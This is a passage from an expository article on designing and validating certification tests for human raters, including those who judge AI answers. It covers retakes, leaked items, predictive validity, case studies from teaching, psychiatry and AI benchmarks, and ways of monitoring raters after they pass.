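Before using the test, the builders should try it on experts who didn't write it, trained raters, and people who haven't read the guidelines. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends making an entry test hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions. If many untrained people pass, the test may be measuring common sense or luck.

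An item that strong candidates miss more often than weak ones may have a wrong gold label, as in Land and Bikel's audit of benchmarks. Its wording may also mislead people who know the subject well. The builders should run several AI models through the test and score simple strategies, such as always choosing the same answer.

### Retakes, leaks and AI use

Joe and colleagues recommend giving candidates at least two attempts at the test, with feedback and more practice between them. Each attempt should use a parallel form, with different items but the same mix and difficulty. Test builders can match the mix in advance, but they need results from real candidates to compare difficulty.

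Letting candidates keep their best result rewards luck. If they can take a 20-item test three times and need 16 correct answers to pass, a rater with 70% accuracy has a 56% chance of passing at least once. The same rater has only about a 6% chance of getting 48 of the 60 items right across all three attempts. However, pooling the scores would penalize someone who improved after training. For a long test, a better rule is to allow one retake after training and count only the new score.

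Feedback helps candidates but can expose the test items. In Joe and colleagues' experience, observers who learn they did badly on one part of a scoring guide commonly review only that part, then often do worse on the others. In their own project, the researchers told candidates only whether they had passed, partly because they had few videos to spare. A project with more items can release scores by type of error without revealing which answers were wrong.

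Leaked items can quickly ruin a test. A rater with 70% accuracy who knows the answers to 30 of 100 items needs to get only 50 of the other 70 right to reach the cut score of 80. The rater's chance of passing rises from 2% to about 45%.

If a project draws each candidate's 100 items at random from a pool of 400, two friends will share only about 25. But ten candidates who share notes would know about 94% of the pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites research showing that raters can defeat hidden gold items by colluding, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag repeated gold questions when the pool is small. Projects should therefore keep adding new items. If a candidate gets 95% of the old items right but only 70% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

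Candidates may also ask an AI model for the answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A candidate who copied a model's answers might score higher on a test that measures agreement than one who worked honestly. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several bot checks, but a candidate could get around the paste block by photographing the screen.

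The project cannot reliably detect whether a candidate has used a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers they thought came from a language model. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. A yes-or-no answer has no style to judge, and a candidate may work fast because they know the subject. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn against penalising people on unreliable evidence. The project could instead ask a candidate it suspects to take a parallel form of the test under supervision.

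Including items that models get wrong makes copying a model's answers less useful, but candidates can still use a model selectively. A supervised test is the best protection if the job forbids AI help. If the job allows AI, a test that bans it throughout would measure the wrong skill.

### Does the test predict later accuracy?

A certification test is useful only if raters who score well on it go on to do accurate work. The direct way to check is to hide new items with gold labels in the raters' ordinary work and compare their accuracy on those items with their test scores.

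Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, studied 45 raters of essays for the Graduate Record Examinations, an admissions test for graduate school. The raters scored a 75-essay test and then 100 more essays, all with established correct scores. Those who did better on the test scored the later essays more accurately, and longer tests predicted this accuracy better. A ten-essay test made the same pass-or-fail decision as the 75-essay test for 87% of raters. That is encouraging, but it measures agreement between the two tests rather than how well the short test predicts later accuracy. Ricker-Pedley also cautions that ordinary scoring is less controlled than the study was.

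Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) report in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that crowdworkers' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This is limited support for very short tests, because one "task" could contain 50 separate judgements and the workers were very similar in accuracy. In the checking task, their accuracy at the end was 89%, give or take 4 points, so predicting 89% for everyone would have missed by only about 3 points. Hata and colleagues also judged accuracy by majority vote, which would hide shared mistakes, although their own check of 1,000 items matched the majority 98% of the time.

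In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) expects such tests to have fairly low reliability and reports supporting data. One likely reason is that training makes candidates similar in accuracy. If their true accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 20-item test has a reliability of about 0.29 and a 100-item test about 0.67. If training narrows the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the reliability of the 100-item test falls to 0.33, even though it measures each person with almost the same precision. A weak correlation between test scores and later accuracy may therefore mean only that the raters are about equally accurate.

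The correlation also looks weaker because people who failed do no later work. A project can get around this by paying some of them to label a batch it won't use. If they are as accurate as those who passed, the cut score is too high or the test measures the wrong thing.

The gold labels for the hidden items should come from experts who did not label the certification test. If the same experts labeled both, a rater who shares their misreading would pass the test and also score well on the hidden items, which would make the test look more valid than it is. Joe and colleagues suggest checking the cut score by having independent outside observers audit raters who scored above and below it. If the auditors are accurate, most raters well above the cut score should do well in the audits and most raters well below it should do badly.

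Hidden items also catch drift, a gradual change in how a rater applies the rules. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than either alone. Workers in that study could see which items were tests and got feedback on them. Hidden items measure everyday work better, but visible ones may do more to improve it, so a project may want both. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a guideline that 10% to 20% of items should be test questions.

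### A specification for raters who check facts in AI answers

This specification puts the parts together for the company in the example. The numbers are starting points for a try-out.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | A pass allows a rater to label claims as accurate or inaccurate without a second reader. It doesn't cover medical or legal claims. |
| **Scored items** | 100 real claims from AI answers: 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate. AI checkers misjudge half of each kind. The mix includes numbers, quotations and facts that have changed recently. |
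| **Other items** | 30 hidden repeats, and 10 new claims that don't count and are there to test the items. |
| **Gold labels** | Two experts check each claim separately, save their sources and don't see any AI verdict. A third settles disputes. Claims that remain disputed go into training. |
| **Conditions** | Same guidelines, search tools and time limits as the job. The job forbids AI help, so the test does too, and someone supervises it. At three minutes a claim, it takes seven hours, in two paid sessions a week apart. The repeats come in the second session. |
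| **Score report** | False claims caught, true claims cleared, results where AI checkers were wrong, share of claims marked inaccurate, and self-agreement. Estimated accuracy on ordinary work, with its margin of error. |
| **Cut score** | At least 40 of 50 accurate claims and 40 of 50 inaccurate ones. Self-agreement guides training but can't fail anyone, because 30 repeats are too few. |
| **Try-out** | 10 experts, 40 trained raters, 20 untrained people and several AI models. An Angoff panel reviews the cut score, and the company checks it again once it has enough raters of known quality. |
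| **Retakes** | One, after more training, on a parallel form. |
| **Security** | Three forms at the start. New claims replace a fifth of each form every three months, and the company reruns new AI models on all of them. |
| **After passing** | One claim in ten is a hidden test item, with gold labels from different experts. The company reviews each rater after every 100 hidden items and retests anyone who has been away for three months. |

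A candidate who copies one of the AI checkers would get about 25 of 50 on each kind of claim and fail both minimums. For honest candidates who are equally accurate on both kinds, the chances of passing are:

| True accuracy on the test's mix of claims | One attempt | Two attempts, with no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Under 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 85% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | Over 99% |

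## How rater certification has worked in practice

Certification schemes have usually tested fewer items than the specification above calls for, and their organisers seldom explain how they chose the pass mark. Most schemes also rely on further checks after a rater passes. One of the best-documented schemes comes from American schools.

### Scoring lessons on video

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project tested ways of judging teachers. Nearly 3,000 teachers volunteered, and about 900 current and former teachers scored more than 15,000 videos of the volunteers' lessons, using several rubrics. According to the Gates Foundation's *Measures of Effective Teaching* (2018), a guide to the project's rating data, raters typically trained online for 17 to 25 hours, then had to qualify by scoring videos that experts had already scored. Those who failed could review the training and try once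 more. On average 77% passed, with rates from 56% for a mathematics rubric to 83% for the Framework for Teaching, a general rubric.

The tests took about four hours each but differed in format and scoring. Joe and colleagues report that each test collected at least ten scores, though some used a single long video and one used 16 short clips. The Framework for Teaching used the two-part rule described earlier, which requires some exact matches and limits large errors. CLASS, a rubric with 12 seven-point scales, gave full credit for any score within one point of the experts'. Its developers first set the pass mark at 80%, then lowered it to 70% so that more people would pass. In the earlier example, a candidate who gave every lesson a 4 scored 70%, which would be enough to pass only under the lower mark.

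The project also lowered other pass marks because it needed enough raters to score the videos on time. Joe and colleagues say that more raters then needed help with calibration, a short test at the start of every shift. Raters had two tries, and about 9% a day failed both and could not score that day.

It is hard to tell how many of these raters were having a bad day and how many were unlucky. If every rater had a 70% chance of passing each try, 9% would fail twice through luck alone (0.3 × 0.3). The same people failing repeatedly would be a better sign of a real problem.

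Each rater also worked under a scoring leader, who had passed a stricter test. Ordinary raters only had to get the scores right, but candidates for scoring leader had to justify their scores or explain why a neighbouring score would be wrong.

### Rating psychiatric symptoms

Clinical trials of schizophrenia treatments often use the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS). A clinician interviews the patient and scores 30 symptoms, such as delusions and tension, from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* (Khan, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2013) describes how one training company certified PANSS raters. Candidates had to be psychiatrists, psychologists with a doctorate, or psychologists with a master's degree and a year's relevant experience. They took a tutorial, scored a video of an interview and then saw the expert score for each symptom and the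 reasons for it.

To pass, a candidate needed an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with the expert scores and had to meet criteria for individual items and for the scale. The experts were four or five psychiatrists or psychologists who had used the PANSS for at least five years. They scored each interview independently, then agreed on the scores used to judge candidates.

The extra criteria are important because a rater who scores every symptom one point too high adds 30 points to the patient's total, yet still gets a perfect 1.00 if the correlation is the consistency form. A rule that accepts any item score within one point would not detect this error either, but a limit on the error in the total would.

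A bigger difficulty is that trials run in many countries. Khan and colleagues analysed scores from 1,169 raters in six regions, who had watched American training videos with translated subtitles where necessary. Scores for several symptoms differed by region. For example, "stereotyped thinking" was the hardest negative symptom to score in every region, but raters in India found it harder than those in the United States or northern Europe.

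Translation problems or different ideas of normal behaviour could explain this. A rater in Delhi whose score differs from the gold score may have misread an American patient, and might do better with local patients. Training everyone to match the same experts makes scores from different sites more comparable, which is necessary in a trial, but it can't show that the experts' interpretation is right for every country.

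### Rating AI answers

AI developers have begun to use similar tests. POLLUX is a benchmark of 2,100 writing, coding and other tasks for Russian-language models. Its raters scored the models' answers on detailed criteria, mostly from 0 to 2, and wrote a reason for each score. According to *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025), expert panels trained the raters with examples of good, bad and borderline texts. To pass the exam that followed, raters' answers had to match the reference answers with a coefficient of at least 0.7.

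When a rater's answer didn't match the experts', a supervisor read the rater's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This is useful because the supervisor may notice a faulty reference answer. But a "matching coefficient" of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a formula. If it means 70% exact matches, a rater could pass with 30% of their answers differing from the experts'.

Martynov and colleagues say that selecting good raters allowed them to use only two per item for the specialised criteria. Elsewhere they say they didn't have enough experts to use more. If two certified raters share a misunderstanding, a second opinion won't reveal it, so the exam only partly replaces a larger panel.

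PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, had a longer selection process. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) report in *PLLuM* that the project received 70 applications for work rating AI answers. Applicants scored answers from 1 to 5, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones where necessary and justified their low ratings. The organisers assessed how well the scores matched gold labels and how good the explanations were.

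Everyone Kocoń and colleagues selected, including the project's own staff, then rated and ranked 100 gold-labelled samples. They received individual reports and discussed difficult cases as a group. Only people whose agreement with the experts met the project's threshold, which the researchers don't publish, could start work. Senior reviewers later made spot checks, looking for extreme scores, tired raters and inconsistent treatment of similar answers.

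A hundred samples is a reasonable length for such a test, but without knowing the passing threshold, an outsider can't tell whether passing meant 95% agreement with the experts or 65%.

### When training improves agreement more than accuracy

Training for these tests can make raters agree with one another without making them agree equally well with experts. A small randomised study found a large gap between the two among medical reviewers. They used a tool from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial might have biased its results.

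da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, recruited four doctoral students who had never used the tool. Two attended a one-hour lecture and received some optional reading. The other two attended the same lecture but also received detailed decision rules and practised on ten papers, discussing their answers with an experienced rater. Their training took about eight hours. Both pairs then judged 56 trials as having a low, unclear or high risk of each kind of bias.

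| Weighted kappa across kinds of bias | Minimal training | Standardized training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two new raters | 0.00–0.38 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Between the pair's joint answer and the experienced raters' | 0.10–0.81 | 0.41–0.90 |

The groups differed by 0.62 to 1.00 in agreement within pairs. They differed by only 0.11 to 0.52 in agreement with the experienced raters, and just two of these differences were statistically significant.

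The two trained students agreed perfectly with each other (a kappa of 1.00) on whether the people measuring patients' results knew which treatment each patient had received, but their agreement with the experienced raters was only 0.41. Anyone who checked only whether the students agreed with each other would have concluded that they needed no more training.

One of the experienced raters had also trained these students, which should have made it easier for them to match the reference answers. The study therefore can't show that they had become more accurate in general. Each group also had only two people, so individual differences may explain part of the result.

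The two minimally trained raters never had a kappa above 0.38 with each other, but after discussion their joint answers reached a kappa of 0.81 with the experienced raters on one question. Low initial agreement need not ruin the final data if raters can resolve their differences well.

*Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026), a pilot in health professions education, found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. Three experienced educators were trained to rate a technique for discussing a student's performance, which involves describing what the student did, saying why it matters and asking what the student was thinking. After about two hours of online practice with immediate feedback, they rated 22 recordings. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for consistency among raters and 0.62 for agreement with the expert standard, which two of the researchers had set.

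The 0.81 may overstate how consistent a typical pair of raters was. Scores from individual pairs of trainees correlated at 0.51 to 0.70, with an average of 0.63, so the higher figure may describe the reliability of their combined scores. By the same pairwise measure, the trainees' average correlation with the two researchers was 0.46. Both figures are lower, but the trainees still agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

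One trainee's ratings correlated with the researchers' at only about 0.25. Setnik and colleagues say this person also agreed poorly with the other trainees, but their table shows correlations of 0.51 and 0.70 with them, and 0.70 is the highest between any two trainees. Choosing raters by their agreement with another trainee could therefore have favored the person furthest from the expert standard.

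The pilot had no test before training, so it can't show that agreement or accuracy improved. The raters later reached consensus on 20 of the 22 recordings through discussion, but that isn't independent evidence that their ratings were correct.

Raters can still differ widely after passing a demanding certification. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), nine anaesthetists trained to rate doctors handling simulated emergencies, and seven qualified after a two-day course and individual coaching. To qualify, they had to match the experts exactly on a list of critical actions, score within one point of them on nine-point teamwork scales, and place overall performance in the same broad band.

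Pairs of these certified raters then scored 18 doctors, each in two emergencies. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.69 for teamwork and other behaviour but 0.57 for technical skill. In one group of eight doctors, one rater's average technical score was 1.9 points higher than the other's in both emergencies. The certification rules may have allowed this difference. If the bands were three points wide, as the scale's labels suggest, two raters could differ by two points and both match the experts' band.

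### Does passing mean that later scores are accurate?

*Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* (2018) argues that a certification scheme needs an explicit standard for how accurate and consistent scores must be before it can measure raters against that standard. It criticises existing schemes for concentrating on measuring raters and treating the cut score as if it were the standard. For example, lowering the CLASS pass mark from 80% to 70% certified more raters, but it did not change how much error teachers could reasonably accept in their scores.

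*Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* (2024) examines whether a few videos are enough to measure a rater's accuracy. It uses MET scores from calibration tests, which raters knew were tests and had to pass to work that day, and from pre-scored videos hidden in their ordinary work. The study compares each rater's average score for a lesson with the experts', squares the difference and identifies the sources of variation in these errors.

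The typical error was about as large as the standard deviation of lesson scores across the project. An error of that size could make an average lesson look better or worse than 84% of lessons.

Less than 10% of the variation in error came from some raters being generally more accurate than others. For most rubrics, more than half came from errors that raters didn't consistently repeat when they saw the same video again. If differences between raters accounted for 5% of the variation, a five-video test would have a reliability of 0.21 and a 20-video test 0.51, using the earlier formula for averaged ratings. A typical certification test uses about five videos, so a rater who does well on one test may do badly on the next. This fits Attali's expectation that such tests are not very reliable.

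The study concludes that it often takes more than 20 videos to show that a rater can distinguish lessons one standard deviation apart. That number may be too high, because the printed formula for the standard error uses the spread of errors on single videos, while a test uses the average of several, which varies less. In the 5% example, the formula gives a standard error for five videos of 0.89 times the single-video spread, but averaging should reduce it to about 0.44 times. This doesn't affect the findings that errors were large and that raters differed little in overall accuracy.

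The data also come only from people who had passed certification. If the test had removed the worst candidates, the remaining raters would be more alike. The study is strong evidence that a short test can't distinguish between certified raters, but weaker evidence that it can't identify very poor candidates.

The people who ran MET never relied on certification alone; they also monitored raters afterwards. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates might have passed their second attempt by luck, but say the monitoring eased this concern. They also say their procedures were meant to control subjectivity, not eliminate it. That is a reasonable defence of using a test to set a minimum and find people who need help, but it doesn't justify telling teachers that certification makes their scores accurate, especially since much of the monitoring also used only a few videos.

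*Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* recommends keeping calibration because discussing a video can expose misunderstandings and give raters more training. It objects to using the results for high-stakes decisions, such as sending a rater home for calibrating poorly one morning.

It remains unclear how much of the error would disappear if more people scored each lesson. The 2024 study found mostly inconsistent errors, which averaging can reduce. But *What is in a Score* (White, 2025) concludes that rater error is largely systematic and that measuring agreement alone misses some of it.

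### Checking raters after they pass

Later checks can make up for some of the weaknesses of a short test, provided a project uses several kinds.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold items | Errors by one rater or the whole team | Errors also present in the gold labels |
| Blind double rating | Differences between raters | Errors that both raters make |
| Repeated items | Inconsistency and changes over time | Errors that stay the same |
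| Drift chart | Gradual changes in strictness | Errors that cancel out in the average |
| Recertification | Forgotten or misunderstood rules | Careless work outside the test |

Suppose a company has 50 certified raters who score AI answers from 1 to 5. It could start by hiding 25 expert-scored answers in each rater's weekly work. The average difference between the rater's scores and the experts' shows whether the rater is too harsh or too generous. The company should also check the size of each error, since a rater who scores half the answers two points too high and the rest two points too low has an average error of zero.

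Next, the company could send a random sample of ordinary answers to two people who can't see each other's scores. This checks real work and needs no gold labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), the Center for Assessment, a US testing consultancy, suggests that agreement figures are popular partly because they are easy to understand and apply, but warns that they may not be enough. In the MET data, all raters tended to misjudge some videos in the same way, so comparing raters with each other understated their errors.

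Joe and colleagues recommend pairing each classroom observer with several others, preferably from different schools, because observers from the same school may agree for the wrong reasons. When two raters disagree, someone still has to work out which is right.

Having raters rescore a few answers after several weeks shows whether each rater still gives the same scores. The company can also have the current team rescore answers from the start of the project, a method called trend scoring. If the average on the same answers falls from 3.4 to 3.1, the team has become stricter. Double rating could miss this, because raters who become stricter together still agree.

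The change may even be an improvement. Joe and colleagues define drift to include movement towards greater accuracy, and the crowdworkers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment did better without help after they had gained experience. Gold labels are needed to tell whether a stricter team is more accurate or just harsher.

A drift chart makes slow changes easier to see. Each week, the company plots a rater's average difference from the gold scores. If the differences on individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 has a standard error of

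$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.2$$

The company could draw warning lines at ±0.4 and action lines at ±0.6 for a rater whose scores are right on average. Chance alone would put about 5% of such raters, or two or three of the 50, outside the warning lines each week, but it would put someone outside the action lines only about once every seven weeks. A single warning should therefore lead to a closer look, not a penalty. Several weeks in a row on the same side of zero are more worrying, even if every point is inside the lines.

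A chart of the average score the rater gives on ordinary work would be much less useful, because the scores should rise if the company releases a better model.

The company can recertify raters after a long break, after a change in the rules, or when other checks clearly show a problem. There is no standard interval. In the anaesthesia study, Sinz and colleagues checked raters periodically and found no drift, although certified raters still differed from one another. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* reports that Jones and Bergin (2019) found a sizable minority of classroom observers whose certification results were unstable from one year to the next. That study looked only at leniency, and with short tests, some of the instability may have been due to chance.

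### When raters recognise the hidden items

Hidden items measure ordinary work only if raters don't know which ones they are, and raters recognise them most easily when they see them twice. If a company has only 50 items with gold answers and hides 25 a week in each rater's work, each rater will have seen all of them after two weeks. MET had a milder version of this problem, because raters who worked in both later phases received the same hidden videos each time.

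Gold items can look different from ordinary ones. Experts may have chosen unusually clear cases, or an old answer may mention last year's news. Raters can also tell each other which items are gold. A rater who recognises these items can take care over them and rush through the rest.

Comparing a rater's scores on old and new gold items can show whether the rater recognizes the old ones, just as it can reveal a leaked certification test. A rater who spends much longer on gold items than on similar ordinary ones may also be recognizing them. The safest remedy is for experts to create new gold labels from recent work after the raters have finished it, because nobody can know in advance which items the experts will choose.

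Raters can also play it safe by giving middle scores, even if they don't recognise any test items. Joe and colleagues suggest checking how often each rater exactly matches the experts' scores at the top and bottom of the scale.

### When raters use AI without saying so

Little is known about how often certified raters secretly use AI. The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues covers researchers' suspicions about crowdworkers' written answers, so it can't be used to estimate the rate among people who choose labels or scores.

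Several of the usual checks could even make a rater who copies a model look better. Two raters who copy the same model will agree with each other, and if the model gives stable answers, each will also agree with their own earlier ratings. If the model is better than the average rater, a rater who copies it may score among the best on the team on random gold items.

Hidden items that the model gets wrong are more revealing. Suppose a rater gives the same wrong answer as a particular model on 5 of 20 such items in a supervised certification test, then on 15 of 20 similar items at home months later. Such a change is very unlikely to be luck. The rater might still have made the mistakes honestly, for example by relying on the same misleading website as the model, so the company should ask them to rate some new items under supervision before accusing them.

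Asking raters to explain their ratings, as POLLUX and PLLuM did, helps less than it used to, because a model can write the explanations too. A short conversation with a rater about a few recent ratings is harder to fake, and it may also show that the rater honestly misunderstood the rules.
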